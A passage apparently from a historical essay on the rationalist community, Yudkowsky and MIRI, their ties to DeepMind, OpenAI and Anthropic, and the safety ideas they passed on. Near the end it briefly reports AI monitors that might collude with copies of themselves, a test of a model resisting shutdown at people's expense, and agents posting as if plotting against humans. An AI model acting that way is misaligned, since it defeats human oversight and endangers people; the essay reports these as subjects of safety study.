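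These are real admissions about how he taught and how he once thought about morality, but they don't address his habit of making dramatic forecasts, which was the main complaint in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*.

### Despair and the sign of the result

Yudkowsky seems to have become less hopeful in private well before the institute's second change of mission. In a passage reproduced by the quotation site Quotewise, he described concluding in 2015 that humanity would "not rise above", and crying about it late at night. He then "fought and fought" until he ran out of things he could try. A commenter on *What just happened*, a 2026 retrospective on AI alignment, linked his despair to the founding of OpenAI in 2015 and took it to mean that he had given up on the world then. But Yudkowsky did not say that in the passage, and he kept trying for years.

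Some of his colleagues were less pessimistic. When a member of MIRI's staff surveyed its researchers, only five replied, and they put the danger at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent. Five answers are too few to represent the whole staff, but they show that people working on the same problem could disagree widely about the danger.

Yudkowsky now talks about the duty to help differently. He says that anything you do about AI will outweigh everything else you do in your life, and that the hard part is making sure it does good and not harm. He thinks even useless research does harm, because it takes up other people's attention and gives them false hope.

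The chance that a person's work does harm matters a great deal to the multiplication Yudkowsky taught his readers in 2008. Suppose the work will change the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, with a 60 per cent chance that the change is for the better and a 40 per cent chance that it is for the worse. The difference between those chances is 0.2, so with eight billion people alive, the average result is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6 lives saved. At 50 per cent the average is zero, and below that it is negative, so the person should not do the work. A firefighter who saves three people does better than any of these. Counting future generations would make the numbers vastly larger, but it would increase the possible harm by the same factor.

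Few of the young people who joined the cause in the 2000s seem to have worried that their efforts might make things worse. Yudkowsky had warned them in general terms that a careless AI project was dangerous, but he had said much less about the possibility that talking, recruiting and raising money could also backfire.

Yudkowsky has said that humanity's prospects started at "dead" and stayed there through everything that his institute or Open Philanthropy tried. If he is right, none of the choices changed the outcome, and the only question left is whether people reasoned well. He doesn't accept good intentions as a defence, for himself or for anyone else. But nobody can check his verdict while people are still alive, and someone who has run out of ideas may be inclined to think that none would have worked.

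Some members judge the institute's record more kindly. The retrospective *What just happened* argues that MIRI at least had a plan that would fail gracefully. The plan started with theory, and when the theory didn't work out, little else happened. Dai objected that the institute had spent years planning for a small team, with perhaps one philosopher, to build a self-improving AI. He took this as evidence that humans are very bad at strategy. The retrospective's author was frustrated by the reply and suspected that Dai had overstated the institute's intentions because he was so keen to show how badly people reason.

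On one question, Yudkowsky has moved close to Dai's old position. According to a footnote in MIRI's 2024 strategy, he and Soares think humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would first enhance human minds, for instance by copying them into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Yudkowsky had considered this route around 2002 and again in 2008, but put AI first both times.

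### People who left

A former research associate of the Singularity Institute wrote in the discussion of *What just happened* that they had joined hoping to do mathematics on decision theory. There was less of it than they expected, but there were a great many emails about saving the world, perhaps several a day for months. The associate, who was also working at Google, tried hard to keep up at first, then became overwhelmed. They had wanted to take part, but now wanted to "just make it go away". They left later that year.

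The associate left because of a full-time job and too much to read, and thought that the same number of emails about knitting might have had the same effect. In their memoirs, the community's thinkers tend instead to attribute departures to a change of belief or a failure of character.

Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. Dai recalls her telling him after 2016 that the institute was recruiting for a serious push towards general AI, and he thinks she wanted him to speak out against it. By 2026 she said that she did not oppose making AI more capable and doubted that people could neatly separate such work from work on safety. One puzzled reader gave her essays to Google's Gemini and asked it to explain her position. Its summary, a poor substitute for asking her, emphasized her openness to the idea that a greater mind might have better values. If the summary is accurate, she has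 moved some way towards a belief that Yudkowsky gave up in the early 2000s.

Others left in anger. One disillusioned participant described going to a last round of community gatherings, hoping to save some of their old belief in the community. They came away convinced that most people there, except Yudkowsky, would admit to wanting money and power if pressed a little. The crowd at those events was much larger and richer than the one at Benton House, so this impression is weak evidence about the people of 2009.

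### Money, and who writes memoirs

Dai and Porter both stayed outside institutions and followed their own interests, but Dai thinks this independence gave him his best ideas, while Porter thinks it left him with nothing to build on. The most obvious difference is that Dai had money. He could spend ten years on a question nobody else cared about, while Porter had to fit his questions around paid work and shared kitchens. Dai advises would-be independent thinkers to watch for chances to get rich quickly, and he admits that most people can't afford to live as he has.

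Yudkowsky, who spent his career at MIRI, which he had founded, eventually accepted a one-off gift of cryptocurrency from outside the organization. He understood that the gift was partly meant to give him enough savings to speak his mind, or change it, without fear for his income. People who left regular jobs for the cause in their twenties rarely had such savings.

All these people were still posting on LessWrong or its sister forum, or still had friends who did, when they wrote about their lives. Members who drifted away in 2003 and took up unrelated careers have little reason to write about SL4. The memoirs therefore come mostly from people who stayed in touch, and they probably make the community seem more important to its members than it was to most of them. Readers may also overestimate how many people still accept the argument about AI, since those who stopped believing it had the least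 reason to stay.

Sotala, Porter, Dai and Yudkowsky are also all men who like to write about ideas. The partner who pressed one of Roko's colleagues to do less, or a donor who gave more than they could afford, might judge the sacrifices differently. All four men wrote their later accounts after AI had started to advance quickly, which made their early interest look more far-sighted than it would have in 2005.

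| | Belief in the 2000s | What he did | What he regrets or criticises in himself | What he would keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala | Technology, and AI above all, would bring abundance and end ageing | Left the lists for AI strategy research, then gave that up | Doing work that made him unhappy, and hoping AI would cure his anxiety | The ideals, without the label |
| Porter | People could and should go beyond the natural human condition | Worked unpaid online for decades | Not persisting with larger projects, and having so little to build on | The hope itself, and the wish to play a part |
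| Dai | AI was dangerous, and a small team was unlikely to win a race to build a safe one | Worked on cryptography, then on philosophy and decision theory as a hobby | Not arguing harder against assumptions that benefited him | Self-doubt and independence |
| Yudkowsky | At first that a superintelligence would be good, later that it would be fatal unless someone designed it with great care | Founded an institute, wrote the Sequences and worked on Friendly AI | Trusting intelligence to bring morality, and teaching theory without practice | Readiness to change the mission |

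## What the community passed on to AI laboratories and safety research

People who knew Yudkowsky, read him or gave him money helped to start companies that built AI, though his own institute never built one. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have some connection with the rationalist community. The evidence for these connections varies a great deal, and so do opinions about whether they did any good.

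### DeepMind

The clearest connection is Shane Legg, the SL4 member who co-founded DeepMind. According to an article Wei Dai cites in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Legg first came across the idea of general-purpose AI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Legg told TIME about a different influence. While working as a software engineer, he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and decided there was a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028, a forecast he still held in 2023. Kurzweil's book came out in 1999, so both accounts may be true. In 2000 Yudkowsky was still urging people to build AI quickly, so his talk is unlikely to have made Legg worry about its dangers.

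Legg started a doctorate in Switzerland in 2003. His thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", proposed a formal definition of machine intelligence. According to TEDAI's *Shane Legg*, it won a research prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute. An old copy of his Wikipedia entry, *Shane Legg*, gives the amount as $10,000, but the only source for that figure is the introduction to an interview on a self-published blog.

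In 2009, Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London. Hassabis was a former chess prodigy and games designer who had turned to neuroscience. The two founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman the next year and went to America to look for money. According to a *Book Review* on the blog Millicosm, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them to Peter Thiel. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. Mallaby (2026) tells the company's history in *The Infinity Machine*.

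Thiel was also the Singularity Institute's largest donor, so Yudkowsky was sharing his best source of money with people who openly meant to build general AI. Dai looked for an explanation and couldn't find one. Jaan Tallinn, another donor to the institute, invested in DeepMind's later funding rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Google bought it in January 2014, reportedly for £400 million.

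Legg has led DeepMind's work on the safety of general AI. He used to ask job applicants how soon they thought such AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He wanted to see how they reacted, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, said talking to him had made her worry about her children's future.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began partly as a reaction to DeepMind. Elon Musk had invested in DeepMind and tried to buy it, but Hassabis preferred Google. Musk distrusted Google and had quarrelled at a party with its co-founder Larry Page, who thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. Hassabis still invited Musk to join a safety board. LessWrong's *Book review* of Mallaby's history quotes his account of a meeting of this board at SpaceX, where Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans.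 They then used those plans, in Mallaby's words, "to double-cross" Hassabis by backing a rival, OpenAI, which opened in December 2015.

The evidence that Yudkowsky played a part in this is a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, from 3 February 2023, which Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI [artificial general intelligence] than anyone else". His reasons were that Yudkowsky had interested many of them in the subject, had helped DeepMind find funding, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Alton, in *The end is nigh*, and many others have repeated the last phrase, but Altman didn't explain what he meant by it.

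Altman co-founded OpenAI, so he should know. But he was also needling a man who kept saying that companies like his would kill everyone, and he added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Yudkowsky thinks the harm OpenAI's founders did by launching it outweighs everything else in their lives.

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In October 2013, when he was a biophysicist at Stanford, Dario Amodei had joined Holden Karnofsky and MIRI's leaders in a discussion of the institute's strategy. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records Yudkowsky's view that civilisation wasn't handling the friendliness of AI on its own, "so our mission: just go do it". Anthropic was founded on a similar idea, that safety-minded people should be among those building the most powerful AI. But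 Amodei was at the discussion to question the institute, and he may well have reached the idea some other way.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, after discussing it with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. His policy was to invest in AI and spend the profits on AI safety. Dai decided not to invest, largely because investing would signal approval. A critic told Tallinn that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars without him, and that owning part of a company makes it harder to speak out against it. Tallinn agreed that signalling approval was a real concern, but a world in which he had said no didn't seem obviously better to him.

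| Date | Event | Evidence | What people have to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Legg hears Yudkowsky speak | An article that Dai cites | That the talk set Legg's course |
| 2010 | Yudkowsky introduces DeepMind's founders to Thiel | Mallaby, and in outline Altman | That nobody else would have paid |
| 2013 | Amodei discusses strategy with MIRI | The published record of the meeting | That it influenced Anthropic |
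| 2015 | Altman, Musk and others start OpenAI | Altman, for Yudkowsky's part in it | What that part was |
| 2021 | Tallinn invests in Anthropic | Tallinn | That the company needed his money |

### Dai's charge and Byrnes's reply

Dai believes the institute's plan to build a Friendly AI helped start the race it was meant to win. He wrote that the plan "predictably inspired others (such as DeepMind and OpenAI)" to join in, and made it very hard for anyone calling for a pause to attract attention or money. Richard Ngo also finds it very plausible that LessWrong's influence on AI risk has done more harm than good. In his view, when members warned of the danger, people with extreme personalities, such as Musk and Altman, rushed to act and often made things worse.

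Steven Byrnes replied that Dai was confusing Yudkowsky's decision to try to build a Friendly AI with his decision to tell the world about superintelligence and its dangers. Yudkowsky could have done either without the other. Byrnes doubted that the attempt to build a Friendly AI had made any real difference. He would be surprised if Hassabis had founded DeepMind to beat MIRI, and guessed that Hassabis expected MIRI to fail and saw it as a safety group with no bearing on his own work. DeepMind's technical approach was also very different from MIRI's.

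Byrnes accepted that the publicity had probably brought superintelligence closer, but said it had also helped create the field of alignment research. He thought that people should normally hear about risks to their lives, and pointed out that in 2004 Dai himself had asked for more publicity.

Byrnes was guessing about Hassabis, but there is good evidence about Legg. In 2008, Legg told Yudkowsky that the institute's team would probably not be first, so he is very unlikely to have started a company two years later because he feared that team would win.

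The distinction works less well for the introduction to Thiel, which Byrnes counted as part of raising awareness. Yudkowsky could have warned people about AI without finding an investor for those who wanted to build it.

Along with his warning, Yudkowsky told readers that careful people should build a superintelligence first, because somebody would build one sooner or later. Anyone who trusts himself more than his rivals can use this argument to justify starting another project. Musk didn't trust Google, and Anthropic's founders had lost confidence in OpenAI. Dai rejects the argument because people tend to think of themselves as good and careful and of others as reckless.

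People can also conclude on their own that AI would be safest if a single project led the world. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", yet he held this view too. He imagined elite scientists working together in seclusion, an idea he took from the Manhattan Project and from *Ender's Game*, a novel about a child genius who saves humanity.

There is less evidence that the plan drowned out calls for a pause, and one reader asked Dai for examples. The safety community resisted the idea of a pause for a long time. In December 2022, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* still had to argue that it was worth considering. It summarised Scott Alexander's reasons for disliking the idea, including that a slowdown would mainly affect the United States and let others get ahead, and that criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies.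 These objections don't depend on MIRI building anything, though they probably came easily to people who had spent years thinking about who should win.

### What would have happened without the group

Yudkowsky and his readers contributed very little to the technical advances behind today's AI. The present boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program from Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto. Researchers at Google later invented the transformer, the type of neural network that most language models use. If the group sped AI up, it did so mainly through the companies.

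Legg and Hassabis already wanted to build general AI when they met Thiel, but in 2010 very few investors would have taken them seriously. Thiel liked the idea partly because it was unfashionable. By late 2012 he had decided not to invest any more, because DeepMind had become too expensive and, in his opinion, too mainstream. So without him, the founders might have found money elsewhere a couple of years later.

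If there was an even chance that DeepMind would have started two years later without Yudkowsky's introduction, and each year of delay would have held up the whole field by three months, then the introduction brought powerful AI forward by an average of three months (0.5 × 2 × 3). These numbers are only illustrative, but the effect is modest unless DeepMind was much more important to the field than assumed here.

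OpenAI may have made a bigger difference. According to Mallaby, it rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar, and ChatGPT's success gave other companies a strong reason to be less cautious. If OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by two years and would not have existed without Yudkowsky, his effect was eight times as large as in the DeepMind example. But only Altman's post suggests that OpenAI depended on him, and Musk's quarrel with Google might have been enough to lead to its founding. However, Musk and Page were quarrelling about superintelligence, and Google's lead came partly from DeepMind, which Yudkowsky had helped to fund.

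Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer of his book was not convinced, because countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have agreed on limits to nuclear weapons. One commenter on the LessWrong post *The toxoplasma of AGI doom and capabilities* argued that market forces would produce general AI sooner or later, so the real choice was between a warning that sped it up and no warning. That is a fair defence of warning people, though a few years could still matter a great deal if safety researchers need them.

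The group may also have affected which companies led AI development. Another LessWrong member had expected general AI to come from finance or from big technology companies with no interest in the danger, and thought it "a clear win" that DeepMind and OpenAI were leading instead. That is a win only if the founders' concerns changed what their companies did. Hassabis had insisted on an oversight committee when he sold DeepMind, but no such committee exists now, and Google has absorbed the company. In 2026 he stepped back from running it to work on medical uses of AI.

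### What safety research inherited

Some members of the group helped develop the methods that AI companies now use. Paul Christiano wrote a mathematics paper with Yudkowsky and others in 2013. In 2017, Christiano, Legg, Dario Amodei and colleagues published a way to train AI on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. They developed it as safety research, because it is hard to write down exactly what people want. OpenAI later used a version of this method to make ChatGPT helpful and polite, which also made it a much better product.

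In early 2026, Dai listed three assumptions that he thought the field had taken from Yudkowsky and that were still doing harm. He called them "founder effects":

1. The main plan is to race to build a Friendly AI before somebody builds an unfriendly one.
2. Metaethics is a solved problem. Questions about values can wait, but researchers have to solve decision theory, which makes it the most important open problem in philosophy for AI safety.
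3. Academic philosophers aren't very good at their jobs, but the problems aren't that hard, so alignment researchers can solve them while building safe AI.

Yudkowsky was now working against the first assumption, and Dai wanted the field to give up the other two as well. He compared AI companies without professional philosophers to a company trying to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. The only professional philosopher he knew of at an AI company was Amanda Askell at Anthropic. Thornley, a philosopher who now works full-time on AI safety, knows of at least a few others there. He also thinks academic philosophers already discuss a fair number of the problems Dai worries about, and is more hopeful than Dai about waiting for smart AIs to help with them.

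Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI agents, strongly disagreed with the list. She thinks researchers do need to race to build a Friendly AI, and that they can also try to ban the unfriendly kind. She believes even very good regulation would only provide more time, so the final solution has to be technical. She thinks philosophers lacked the right tools, which theoretical computer science now provides, but doesn't think they are especially bad at their jobs. She also warned against being so sceptical that half-formed ideas never get a chance to develop.

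Another LessWrong member accused Kosoy of repeating the mistake of OpenAI, which had set out to make sure that general AI would benefit everyone and had drifted into wanting to be the one to build it. Kosoy replied that by racing she meant working as fast as possible, not trying to beat other people, and that she had signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. The member accepted this for her own research, but pointed out that MIRI in its early years had kept its research closed and trusted nobody else to build a superintelligence. That is a good reason to take Dai's first point seriously as a claim about history, even if Kosoy is right about what researchers should do now.

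A third reader thought the search for correct values was hopeless, arguing that no system of ethics is simply true and that putting the question into mathematical form removes everything that made people care about it. Kosoy objected that someone who doubts everything in this way has no reason to take part in the argument. If the reader is right, hiring more philosophers won't produce the answer Dai wants, though they might stop a company from assuming it already has one.

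Dai has called AI safety's interest in decision theory a fluke. He thinks that in most possible histories, nobody like Yudkowsky would have made the subject so central. He had seen little sign of interest in it at OpenAI or Anthropic, where Yudkowsky had less influence, but a researcher who talks to safety staff at these companies told him that it comes up fairly often in private.

Decision theory comes up because companies use AIs to watch other AIs, and the watcher may be a copy of the model it is watching. This resembles the old puzzle of playing a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of yourself. If the two reason alike, the watcher might let the other's misbehaviour pass and count on the same treatment in return. Dai thought this was a much smaller concern than the original one, that an AI with the wrong decision theory might give in to threats or fail to cooperate with other AIs, with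 catastrophic results.

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published a study of the culture of the AI safety field in the journal *First Monday*. They looked at web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and argued that these practices reinforce one another, because the same community recruits people, teaches them what to worry about and produces the research that supports the worry. LessWrong had worked in much the same way on a smaller scale. The study explains how a belief can spread without much outside scrutiny, but it doesn't establish whether the belief is true.

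The early community's worries have lasted better than its methods. In January 2026 Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, described the best test he knew of for how well-behaved a model is. One AI makes up a situation and tries to get the model to misbehave in it, and another AI judges what the model did. The situation might be that the model is about to be shut down unless people come to harm, which people on SL4 would have recognised. But Yudkowsky had wanted a finished theory before anything was built, while Anthropic builds the model, tests it and then corrects its training.

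Leike reported that simple changes to training had almost eliminated one serious kind of misbehaviour in these tests, but this did not reassure Dai. A few days later, some AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for AIs, were writing as though they were plotting against people. They may only have been playing a part, but Dai took their posts as a sign that the training doesn't hold up well in unfamiliar settings.

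### The institute's campaign to stop superintelligence

In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It wants the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them secure. The change was less sudden than it looks beside MIRI's first mission statement, because MIRI had already softened its aims several times.

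| Year | The institute's stated aim |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI |
| 2007 | Develop "safe, stable, and self-modifying" general AI |
| 2010 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, and improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
| 2013 | Do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary", build such an AI |
| 2023 | Persuade governments to halt progress towards it |

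Yudkowsky and Soares put the case to a wider public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that companies don't design modern AIs in detail but grow them through training, so nobody really chooses what the AIs end up wanting. They think a superintelligence made this way would very probably want things that leave no room for people, and would be able to get them. A month earlier, MIRI had posted *The Problem*, a free introduction to the subject, on LessWrong, partly because the book "is long and costs money".

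Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want an international authority to monitor powerful computer chips. They suggest a low limit of about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, and it would be illegal to keep more than that unmonitored. In 2000 Yudkowsky had been ready to move his project abroad to escape restrictions on AI, which his present plan would make a crime.

Yudkowsky has also changed his mind about bans. He once opposed banning nanotechnology because rogue states would carry on developing it, and critics now say much the same about his proposed ban on superintelligence. In a magazine essay in March 2023, he answered that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. An airstrike would be no use against the "brain in a box in a basement" that he described in 2008.

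Yudkowsky has therefore reversed his view of what people should do about superintelligence now, but he hasn't given up on building it eventually. As Byrnes understands his position, a ban could delay it by perhaps a decade or two, after which humanity would need another plan. Yudkowsky hopes that by then enhanced humans will be able to build superintelligence safely.

Dai has said he would be more inclined to excuse the institute's earlier plan if it had also said at the time that nobody should build general AI. He couldn't remember it saying so, and a couple of AIs he asked to search found no such statement from before its latest change of direction.
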